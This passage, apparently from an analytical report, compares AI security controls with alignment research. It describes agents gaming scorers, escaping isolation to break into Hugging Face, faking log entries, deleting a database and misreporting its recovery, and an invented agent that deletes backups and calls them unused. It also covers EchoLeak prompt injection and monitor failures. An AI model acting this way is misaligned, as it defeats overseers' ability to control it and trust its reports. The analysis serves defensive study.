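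This kind of explanation can become circular, because a critic can say of anything a document covers that its authors had a tool for it. A better test is a concern that goes uncovered even though the tools for it exist, such as scheming. Security teams have long dealt with people who behave well only while someone is watching, using decoy credentials and unannounced checks. The six agencies applied the same thinking to AI agents when they recommended varying the timing and conditions of evaluations.

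Most other security authors had the same tools but did not use them this way, so a lack of tools can't be the reason. Either they had not come across the idea of a scheming model or they did not take it seriously. The first explanation is plausible for many of them, because Severin Field's survey of AI experts found little familiarity with alignment theory outside safety research.

### Do practitioners think the risk is remote?

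*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for not taking catastrophic misalignment seriously. They regard it as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They expect AI to change the economy only as fast as organisations change, as electricity did. Businesses, they argue, will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a dangerous system should fail where less is at stake. They favour controlling AI with methods that include monitoring and least privilege. A security specialist who shared these views would write a list much like OWASP's.

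Their argument does not account for scheming, because a model that behaves well until the stakes are high would pass the trial period. The trial period can also end without anyone deciding to end it. PocketOS, for example, never chose to trust its agent with the live database.

Practitioners may still hold this view. The few industry professionals in Field's survey leaned that way, but possibly none of them had written a security list. Asking the people who wrote the lists would be more informative.

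Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, then inequality, concentrated power and damage to democracy matter more than the catastrophes alignment researchers fear. If trade writers shared this outlook, they would leave out scheming but write a good deal about concentrated power, yet they leave out both. A belief that catastrophe is remote could explain why they omit scheming, but it makes their omission of concentrated power harder to explain.

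### Racing and concentrated power

Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that companies report risks to their own finances and neglect those that harm markets, institutions and the public. Racing and concentrated power are risks of the second kind, and a large developer that admitted to either would invite regulators to act. Franklin makes the same point about AI laboratories' safety policies. On economic and systemic risks, Google DeepMind's policy scored 0.0 and Anthropic's scored 0.3, and Franklin doubts that any company will write binding rules about its own market concentration.

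If self-interest explains why these concerns drop out, outsiders should be more willing to raise them. They apparently are more willing to raise racing, if the count of 251 federal documents is roughly right, but not concentrated power, which only 21 federal documents mention and only one addresses with detailed measures. Hung and colleagues suggest that such questions are hard to agree on because they concern how society should share benefits. A technical standard can avoid these questions, and a bill that needs votes from both parties may have to avoid them.

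Self-interest should also lead some deployers to complain about concentrated power, since a bank or a retailer pays more if a few companies control the best models. Saeri's team found no deployers that acknowledged this risk either. But the MIT category concerns unfair distribution and inequality in society, so the team might not have counted a company's warning in its annual report that it depends on two or three AI suppliers. The figures could therefore miss ordinary commercial worry about the power of AI developers.

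## Which practical risks does alignment research neglect?

Alignment researchers publish little about what AI systems do to patients, bank customers and ordinary users after release, or about how well the safeguards around a model work in practice. Engineers from older safety-critical industries say that alignment researchers test finished models without asking whether anyone designed them to be safe. Alignment researchers reply that companies already have commercial reasons to fix such problems, which is true for some of the problems.

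The evidence is indirect, because the published counts cover AI research or AI safety research as a whole, not alignment research alone.

### How much research covers AI in use?

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) concludes that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and testing before release. The study collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or six American universities. A keyword search and an OpenAI language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and a language model then sorted these into eight categories by title and abstract.

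The categories partly guarantee that conclusion, because the alignment category is labeled "pre-deployment" and so counts every alignment paper as work done before release, whatever it studied. The testing and evaluation category is more informative. Two language models estimated that only 15% to 35% of its papers dealt substantively with AI in use, although they left many papers unclassified. The split looked similar for companies and universities. Universities don't sell models, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation. Another likely reason is that outsiders rarely see companies' records of how people use their products.

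Strauss's team also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight high-risk areas. They split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so the numbers below are rounded shares.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Accuracy (hallucinations, coding errors) | 28 | 24 | 55% |
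| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Behaviour (flattery, persuasion, addiction) | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

Together these areas account for 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities', whether or not they concern safety. Most of the medical and financial papers don't. If the last column applies to both groups combined, only about 16 of the 62 medical papers and 8 of the 45 financial papers were about safety.

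The search could also have missed a lot of relevant work. Strauss and colleagues list only hospitals, health insurance and clinicians as medical terms, so their search might miss a paper about diagnosing patients. They also left out developers' system cards.

Universities published about 2.3 papers for every company paper overall, but nearly six in medicine and more than six on misinformation. The two groups published almost equal numbers of papers on accuracy. This fits the idea that companies study the failures that cost them sales, since customers quickly notice hallucinations and coding errors. Strauss's team also found that only universities still gave attention to ethics and bias, although most of the large developers in Saeri's study acknowledge discrimination as a risk.

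For companies that build on another developer's model, the most important research gap concerns safeguards. The developer's own chatbot may have filters that are missing when other companies use the same model through its programming interface. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how widely, or how well, these companies add their own. Only four papers in their collection dealt with moderation and filtering. Security lists recommend such measures, but there is little research on which ones work.

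The collection ends in March 2025, and some gaps have narrowed since. For example, Strauss's team found hardly any work on the safety of agents, but *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* later studied them in real use.

### How far apart are safety and ethics researchers?

Alignment researchers could cover more present harms, such as bias, by working with AI ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these 6,442, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 (9.5%) both.

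They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

The 83.1% appears to leave out half the people in the network. About 51% of the repeat authors had matched terms from both fields, and Roytburg and Miller call them "mixed". The three percentages fit together if, of every 100 links, 47 join two safety specialists, 36 join two ethics specialists and 17 cross between them:

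47 ÷ (47 + 17) ≈ 73%

36 ÷ (36 + 17) ≈ 68%

(47 + 36) ÷ 100 = 83%

That leaves no room for links to mixed authors, who have published on both subjects. Specialists do favor links within their own field, since random pairing would put only about half their links there. But the headline figure doesn't cover the many mixed authors. Some of them may be misclassified, because a security paper that mentions fairness could match both sets of terms.

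Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people connect the two fields. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains connecting safety specialists to ethics specialists. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, which would happen without any divide. They call the connections fragile because the top 1% lose their role entirely once the 100 best-connected authors are removed, but the same thing happens in their randomised networks.

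Co-authorship distance is better evidence of the divide between safety and ethics researchers, which is real but moderate. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random.

One complaint is that work on catastrophes distracts from present harms. Roytburg and Miller describe a complaint in the other direction too, that engineers find it hard to turn a demand for "justice" into a change to a model. They propose shared tests that would require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly.

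### What worries AI researchers most?

Alignment researchers' priorities are unusual even within AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of people who had posted AI papers on a public preprint server. The survey went out in June and July 2024, and 7.6% of those invited responded. The team hand-sorted 3,718 answers to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

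Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the answers, and alignment and control in 4.0%. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) were more common. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Adding the team's categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment to existential risk and alignment brings the total to at most 12%.

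Respondents to this question could name only one worry, so a low figure does not mean that few people share the concern. For example, according to Tech Brew (2025), 77% of respondents to the same survey were concerned about misinformation when they could choose from a list, but fewer than 9% named it as their greatest worry. Existential risk could be a common second or third worry. When experts in Severin Field's survey were asked directly about catastrophic risks, most thought technical researchers should be concerned about them.

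"Misuse" is also vague. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents described a particular use. Someone who wrote "misuse" could have been thinking of students' essays or of biological weapons, so these answers can't all be counted as concern about everyday risks.

Some of the disagreement again comes from different expectations about AI capabilities. Among respondents who thought artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most tasks) was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the others. The answers date from mid-2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities.

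O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers should work on risks of clear public concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". The survey can't support that on its own, because the number of people who worry most about a risk doesn't show how serious it is. An earlier report on the survey, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), is more awkward for alignment research. It finds that the people building AI hope it will embody human values, yet they overlook the social sciences, which study what people value and how institutions treat them.

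### Harm from a system that works as intended

Khlaaf's point that a system can meet its requirements and still be unsafe applies to office work as well as driving. Suppose a clinic asks an agent to keep its appointment book full. The agent works out which patients often miss appointments and double-books their slots, as the clinic hoped. Patients with unreliable transport or unpredictable working hours then wait longest when they do turn up. The agent would still pass a test of whether it followed the clinic's intentions.

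Khlaaf argues that human values are also a kind of requirement, and that a system built to respect them still needs a separate assessment of how it might hurt people. An alignment researcher could say that the clinic's agent should have respected the patients' interests as well as the clinic's, but somebody would still have to ask who waits when two patients arrive for one slot.

Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain from self-driving cars. It describes the conditions in which a system is supposed to work properly, such as certain roads and weather. An assessor can look for hazards within those conditions and ask what happens if the system leaves them. General-purpose models have no such description, and Khlaaf considers their risks intractable to evaluate without one because the models have too many possible uses. The clinic could write a description for its own agent,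 for example by limiting it to routine appointments for adults. The developer cannot do this for every customer, so alignment tests of the model alone will always miss some of the harm.

### Safety cases that start too late

Alignment researchers have tried to learn from safety engineering. Since 2024 they have been very interested in the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that the alignment version keeps the name and the justification but leaves out much of the practice.

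In aerospace, engineers start work on a safety case at the design stage and continue until the aircraft is retired. They test whether an engine survives a bird strike, but the argument for safety also rests on their decisions at every earlier stage. Alignment researchers mostly start a safety case once the model exists, and argue that it is safe to release because testers found no dangerous behaviour. That argument is particularly weak for a model that may recognise tests, so alignment researchers have their own reasons to take the criticism seriously.

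Feakins and colleagues also question which harms these arguments cover. One influential framework is limited to catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazard only at that level. The PocketOS deletion would fall far below the threshold, and so would a chatbot whose flattery worsened one person's mental illness. Safety engineers would enter both in a hazard log, which records what could cause harm and what must be done about it.

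The older methods can help only to a limited extent. Engineers can usually explain why a turbine blade holds, but nobody can yet explain a language model's behaviour from its training in the same way. Alignment researchers rely on tests partly because they have little else. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods may not transfer, and they praise the rigour of alignment researchers' evaluations. Their example of a safety case includes deceptive alignment and sorts the evidence by stage, from training to monitoring after release. This would reveal any stage for which a developer had no evidence, but would not supply new evidence that a model was honest.

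### Does commercial pressure already pay for product safety?

Some alignment researchers would accept much of this criticism and still not change what they work on. Their argument from neglectedness is that companies already pay for product safety, so an extra researcher does more good on problems that companies have no reason to solve. The AI researcher Andrew Critch made an early version of this argument in 2020 about robustness, a system's ability to keep working when conditions change. He wrote that robustness had never been especially neglected because "myopic commercial incentives push so strongly in favor of progress on it".

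A simple model shows how the argument works. Suppose that every doubling of the people working on a problem brings the same amount of progress. The value of one more person is then proportional to the problem's importance divided by the number already working on it. If product safety were five times as important as misalignment but had 1,000 researchers to misalignment's 100, the comparison would be:

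Product safety: 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.005

Misalignment: 1 ÷ 100 = 0.01

The extra person would do twice as much good on misalignment, even though product safety matters more. With these invented numbers, product safety becomes the better choice if fewer than 500 people actually work on it. The argument therefore depends on whether companies fund product safety work.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, was about better ways to train models on human feedback, a technique that began as safety research and turned out to make chatbots more useful. Only one paper was about deliberately building misaligned models to study them. Such work does little for a product, and Delaney and colleagues point out that it could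 alarm the public or create legal liability. Anthropic later published experiments on blackmail and sabotage, which suggests that at least one company will publish alarming results despite these risks.

The same figures raise two problems for the argument. If commercial value is a reason to leave a problem to companies, that reason also applies to training on human feedback, which many people count as alignment research. And none of the 80 papers was mainly about harm from several AI systems interacting, a practical risk that OWASP lists twice, although Delaney's team note that their search missed some relevant work at DeepMind. They also say companies may hold back because it is hard to assign blame when several developers' systems fail together.

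Critch took neglectedness into account but still valued work on some practical risks. He scored research areas from 0 to 10 for how much they would help prevent human extinction or something comparably bad, and called the scores entirely subjective. He gave robustness 1, fairness 6 and accountability 8. He reasoned that companies find it harder to call a rule impossible once researchers have shown how to comply with it, so work on fairness now makes it easier to govern more dangerous systems later.

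### Harms that customers may not notice

Commercial pressure is most effective at correcting failures that make customers complain or leave. A person who relies on a chatbot so heavily that their own skills decline may do neither, and may even use the product more. Chalkidis and Søgaard (*Brainrot*, 2026) searched the roughly 18,000 papers that leading AI conferences published in 2025. More than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only 10 dealt with harm to people's thinking or mental health. At the conferences they examined, they found two papers on addiction to AI and none on the loss of skills.

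A keyword search of titles and abstracts will have missed some relevant work, such as studies of flattery that never mention mental health, but the number of papers it found is still tiny compared with the level of concern. In the London survey, 2.3% of researchers named loss of skills as their greatest worry about AI, about two-thirds as many as named existential risk.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons why these harms are neglected, including that they develop slowly and are hard to measure, and that university researchers tend to follow the industry's agenda. They also see no economic reason for a company to encourage people to use its chatbot less. If they are right, neither alignment researchers nor companies are doing much about these harms, and that neglect is a reason to study them. Alignment researchers could still give priority to misalignment because it might kill far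 more people, but that argument is about severity and depends on disputed forecasts of what future systems will do.

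## What are deployed systems actually protected against?

Deployed systems are best protected against harm that an agent has no means of causing. Access limits and backups that the agent can't reach help whether a harmful action results from an attack, a mistake or the model's own goal. Filters on incoming text help only against attackers. Approval steps and logs protect less than they seem to if they depend on the agent's own account of its work. In a 2026 survey of large enterprises, only about a third said they limited agents to the access their tasks required.

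### Three reasons to delete the backups

Suppose a company spends $40,000 a month on cloud storage and tells an agent to cut the bill by $8,000. The agent finds only $5,000 of waste. The backups cost $12,000 a month, so it deletes them and reports that it removed unused storage. PointGuard AI uses a similar case to explain rogue agents, but the deletion could have at least three causes.

If an agent deletes a company's backups and reports that they were unused, the company sees the same report and the same lower bill whatever the cause. An attacker might have hidden an instruction in a supplier's invoice that the agent read. The agent might have mistaken the backups for abandoned files because nobody had opened them for a year. Or training might have rewarded lower bills so consistently that the agent learned to pursue them regardless of what the company lost. In that last case, the agent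 may have information that the company wants its backups, but call them unused because an accurate description would get the deletion rejected.

Trade guides recommend eight main kinds of protection, starting with filters. An input filter scans what the agent reads for text that looks like an instruction. It might catch the invoice, but the other two cases contain no hostile text. An output filter checks what the agent is about to write or do. A filter for leaked personal data would miss a deletion, but a rule against deleting anything labelled as a backup would stop it, whatever the cause.

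Least privilege would also stop all three versions, if the agent's account could read bills and remove temporary files but not touch backups. But a cost-cutting agent needs permission to delete something, so the company has to label its storage accurately enough to separate backups from files that are safe to delete. It also has to keep other credentials out of the agent's reach, which PocketOS did not do.

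Giving each agent its own identity would let the company see which agent was responsible for the deletion and cancel that agent's account without stopping the others. It would not prevent the deletion or show why the agent did it.

Human approval depends on what the reviewer sees. Suppose an agent submits the request "remove 40 unused volumes, saving $12,000 a month". It could write this whether it had made an honest mistake or was misleading the reviewer, and the reviewer couldn't tell which from the request alone. A list taken directly from the cloud provider, with the label on each volume, would expose the problem in both cases.

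Logs have the same weakness. The provider's log would record the deletion, the time and the account, while the agent's summary would record that it had removed unused storage. Both help only after the event, and only if somebody reads them.

Anomaly detection compares activity with the usual pattern. It would probably raise an alarm if a cost-cutting agent deleted 40 storage volumes in a minute, but it might not if the agent deleted two a day for 20 days, because such an agent deletes storage every day.

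A shutdown control limits further damage but doesn't restore what was lost, and in a case as fast as PocketOS, nobody could have used it in time. Recovery depends on backups, which the agent destroyed in this example. The company therefore needs a second copy in an account the agent can't reach, or a delay before any deletion becomes final. Railway's 48-hour delay would be enough if somebody noticed the deletion in that time. But if the agent reports success, the company may not notice until it next needs to restore something, which could be months later.

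| Protection | Causes it helps against | If the agent misreports its work |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Attack only | No difference |
| Output filter | Any, if a rule covers the action | Works if it checks the command itself |
| Least privilege | Any | Still works |
| Agent identity | Any, but only for tracing | Still works |
| Human approval | Any | Fails if the reviewer relies on the agent's account |
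| Logging | Any, after the event | Fails if the agent writes the log |
| Anomaly detection | Any, if the behaviour is unusual | Works if it monitors actions |
| Shutdown | Any, once somebody notices | Comes later, perhaps too late |
| Backups | Any, if the agent can't delete them | Work until the copies expire |

Only the input filter is useless without an attacker. So a company that follows the security lists will have many controls that also work against misalignment, even if the lists describe the danger as an attack. These protections depend more on whether the agent reports honestly than on whether anyone attacked it.

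### EchoLeak and the Replit deletion

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. Security researchers showed in 2025 that an outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee and get Copilot to leak internal data. Copilot had a filter for such instructions, but the researchers got past it. No approval step could have helped, because the employee did not have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no customer who had lost data through it.

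Limits on what Copilot could read, and on where it could send information, would have contained the leak even if nobody had recognised the email as malicious. Such limits would also make the assistant less useful, since people use it because it can read so much. The security explanation of this case is complete without a theory of Copilot's goals.

The Replit deletion involved no attacker. The freeze on changes was only an instruction from the user, the investor Jason Lemkin, so it relied on the agent to obey. A permission limit would have blocked changes even if the agent disobeyed. After deleting the database, the agent told Lemkin that it could not be restored, but he restored it.

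The agent misreported the situation in this case, and the backup worked only because the user checked. Someone who believed the agent would have given up on data that was still there. Nobody has established whether the false statement was an error or concealment. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which helps in either case.

### How did OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face?

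In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software by giving tens of thousands of agents, supposedly isolated from each other, a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them contacted each other through a service OpenAI had provided for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, the agents ran code on 41 server processes in Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

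The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents that cheated by looking for solutions online. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answer to any task, and that they broke into Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, and they wanted to get round that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented one. Hiding the answers better would be a useful precaution if OpenAI is right about the motive, but it would have changed little if METR is right.

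Of the four incidents, this one is closest to the learned-goal version of the backup example. OpenAI reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible and found agents that had earned positive scores after exceeding the limits of their task. One had given itself full control of its test machine to set the time on a social media post. Training then reinforced such behaviour, which became more frequent during one run.

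Impossible tasks made things worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

A company puts an agent under similar pressure by asking it to find $8,000 in savings when there is only $5,000 of waste. The company can reduce that pressure by checking that a target is achievable and by accepting "I could not do this" as a result.

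OpenAI had most of the protections in the table, in some form. Its isolation failed because the agents shared one service and used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. Many of the agents also used the same login until early July, which made their activity harder to tell apart.

Monitoring worked at first. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents in an earlier run that were using the service as a message board and as a way into other systems, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the service crashed, and OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents set up a new message board the next day.

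OpenAI next detected suspicious activity on 19 July, 22 days after that first alert and six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, still unaware that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A shutdown control is of little use if the people who could use it don't think the situation is serious enough to do so.

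METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained faked entries, in which the agent had run a different command from the one shown, although all the faking was on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that no such attempt it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true, because an unedited log is still misleading if the command it records is not the one that ran.

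OpenAI found little evidence that the agents also tried to fool human reviewers, and their written reasoning openly described their attempts to trick the scorer. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring this reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible given how open the reasoning was, but OpenAI expanded the system already knowing what it had missed.

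Customers have some protections that OpenAI switched off for these tests. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that come with its coding product cut the tendency to break into outside systems to less than 1% of the original rate. Explicit instructions had a much smaller effect in Anthropic's blackmail tests. A hundredfold reduction applied directly to the 700 attackers would have left seven, who might have been too few to find one another.

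### The Binance theft

The largest loss of the four came from an ordinary attack. In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and American agencies blamed North Korea, which denied it. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises the company's investigation. An engineer received a fake job offer in September and, during the second interview, downloaded an assignment that contained malicious code. Binance's security software did not detect it. By 20 October the attackers were moving to other employees' devices, and on 29 October they began transferring money with stolen credentials.

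AI played a supporting role in the theft. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, and EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on the company's wallets. Nothing in these accounts suggests that an AI system pursued its own goal, so a perfectly aligned tool could have been just as useful to the thieves.

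Least privilege is the most important protection here, for AI tools as much as for engineers. The first transfers, of almost $400 million, set off an alert early enough to be useful, but another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left while staff were investigating. Binance said it lost valuable time because it had to work out procedures for revoking access while the attack was under way. Its defences were still considerable, since it had caught 57 other North Korean attempts that year.

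According to the Associated Press's *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026), most of the money moved in about 20 minutes. No backup can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer. Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, and Binance said it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by the end of October. An exchange can replenish customers' balances without recovering the stolen money.

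These four cases and PocketOS are famous, not a representative sample. They also can't include an agent that misreported its work so well that nobody noticed.

### How many companies have these protections?

The most detailed figures come from a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), reported in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026). The leaders' companies all had at least 1,000 employees and were using or evaluating agents. EMA prepared the survey for Cequence, which sells products for controlling agents and therefore gains if companies conclude that their controls are weak.

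| EMA finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Gave agents least privilege | 32.7% |
| Checked permission at the moment an agent acts | 34.2% |
| Required and enforced a separate identity for every agent | 54.5% |
| Could contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes | 32.2% |
| Could not easily produce a full record of an agent's last 30 days | 46% |
| Had no reliable list of their agents | 47% |

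The 65% in the headline is less alarming than it sounds because it includes near misses. According to TechInformed, 29% of respondents reported a measurable effect on the organisation, and the other 36% reported a near miss that somebody caught before it did material harm, which can be a sign that the controls worked. If the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 65% would be about 7 points either way, but people who agree to a survey on agent security may well have had trouble with agents.

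Most of these companies believed they had the strongest protection in the table, least privilege, but did not enforce it. Of the respondents, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, yet only 32.7% gave agents least privilege. Even if everyone in that 32.7% was confident, at least 61% of respondents were confident without enforcing least privilege (94% − 32.7%).

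EMA also found that about 30% of agent projects had stalled or ended, many leaving working credentials behind. These credentials are dangerous for the same reason as the token the PocketOS agent found. Seven of the organisations said a customer or partner was most often the first to tell them about an agent's out-of-scope behaviour.

In a survey of 600 chief information security officers published by Trellix, another security vendor, respondents put the average time to notice an insider incident at roughly seven hours and the time to deal with it at eight more (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*). That total of fifteen hours is 45 times as long as the 20 minutes in which most of Binance's money left, but well within the 48 hours that Railway now allows for undoing a deletion. A simple delay may therefore protect many companies better than faster monitoring would.

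The 15 hours is an average across all kinds of insider incidents, based on respondents' recollections. At companies that had any incidents, careless people caused an average of 43% of them, malicious people 29%, and AI or other autonomous systems 28%. Trellix reports that 95% of companies had an insider incident linked to an AI agent or other autonomous system in the past year, a figure that includes trivial incidents as well as serious ones. Nearly four in five respondents already included agents in their definition of insider risk, but 52% had no insider-risk strategy in operation.

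Two further surveys found similar problems. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and that detection and response took hours or even days. Palo Alto Networks found that 40% of organisations struggle to retrace what their agents did (Pogorelec, 2026, *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*). This is close to EMA's 46%, which makes it less likely that either vendor's figure is an accident, though both firms sell to the same worried customers.

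None of the published results separates incidents into attacks, mistakes and tendencies of the model, so they can't show what share of incidents comes from misalignment. Separating them would be hard, because a company that struggles to retrace what an agent did can't work out why the agent did it.

### Has anyone independent checked?

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the closest thing to an independent audit. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days and studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the work.

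OpenAI limited the investigation to how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's response or its planned repairs, so they did not audit the guardrails. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says that, apart from cases it flags, this removed nothing important to its conclusions. Because there was so much material, the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR also admits that, in making decisions about the report, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

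OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and Binance hired a security firm to review its investigation. Both reviews may be rigorous, but each company chose its own reviewer. No comparable audit of how an ordinary deployer controls its agents appears to be public. This is a serious gap, because deployers' confidence in their controls is a poor guide to how well those controls work.

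METR wants AI companies to record incidents systematically and investigate the worst of them. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask which "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Investigators can seldom answer these questions from public incident databases, because the databases depend on voluntary reports that usually leave out an agent's reasoning.

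### If access limits work, does the motive matter?

A head of security could accept everything alignment researchers say and still reasonably ignore most of it. If the cost-cutting agent can't delete backups, the company is protected from the invoice, the mistake and the learned goal alike, and doesn't have to find out which one it faced. METR had raw transcripts and six days on site and still presented its answers on the agents' reasoning as preliminary, and a retailer or hospital would have much less evidence.

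OpenAI's response supports this view. Although its agents had done what alignment researchers warn about, much of its plan consisted of stricter isolation, tighter network limits and better alerts. The report says that security fundamentals, including least privilege, "remain as vital as ever". Two-thirds of the companies in EMA's survey did not have least privilege, so they should almost certainly work on that before studying deception in models.

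This is a convincing argument about what to do first. It is less convincing as an argument that nothing else is needed, because a useful agent has to have some access that could do harm. Suppose that access limits rule out 90% of the harmful things an agent might attempt. Reviewers then catch 80% of the rest, and log checks catch 80% of what the reviewers miss. Out of 1,000 harmful attempts, the number that succeed would be:

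Agent reports honestly: 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4

Agent misleads both checks: 1,000 × 0.1 = 100

Without access limits, the figures would be 40 and 1,000. In this invented example, access limits reduce the harm by a factor of 10 and honest reporting by a factor of 25. Nobody knows the real proportions. But if reviewers and logs both rely on the agent's account, a company that counts them as two further layers of protection may have neither.

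The company can fix much of this by taking its evidence from records that the agent can't write to, such as the cloud provider's log. This works well for a deletion, which is easy to recognise, but less well when the job itself is hard to judge. Suppose the agent redesigns the backup system, delivers thousands of lines of configuration and reports that it has tested recovery. Staff can run their own recovery test, but they can't repeat all the work, since they used an agent to avoid doing it. As agents improve, companies will give them more of this kind of work, and people will be able to check a smaller share of what agents do independently.

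Tests before launch have the same problem if a model can recognise them. METR was reassured in its October review by limits in capabilities, but those limits will not last.

Access limits also become less effective as models become more capable, and here the agent's motive does matter. An agent that deletes backups by mistake will normally stop when it is denied access. The agents at OpenAI kept trying for days, and the company found that the longer a model worked, the more likely it was to probe the limits of its environment. Permission limits that are ample for an agent that makes mistakes may therefore be too weak for one that keeps looking for a way around them. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each purpose, on the assumption that a capable model may defeat any one of them.

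The cause also determines what will go wrong next. Blocking the attacker's invoices deals with the injection, and better labels deal with the mistake. If the agent has learned to lower bills regardless of the harm, neither fix will change what it does elsewhere. Once it can no longer delete backups, it could save money by keeping the company's logs for a week instead of a year, which would leave the company with less evidence of what it did afterwards.
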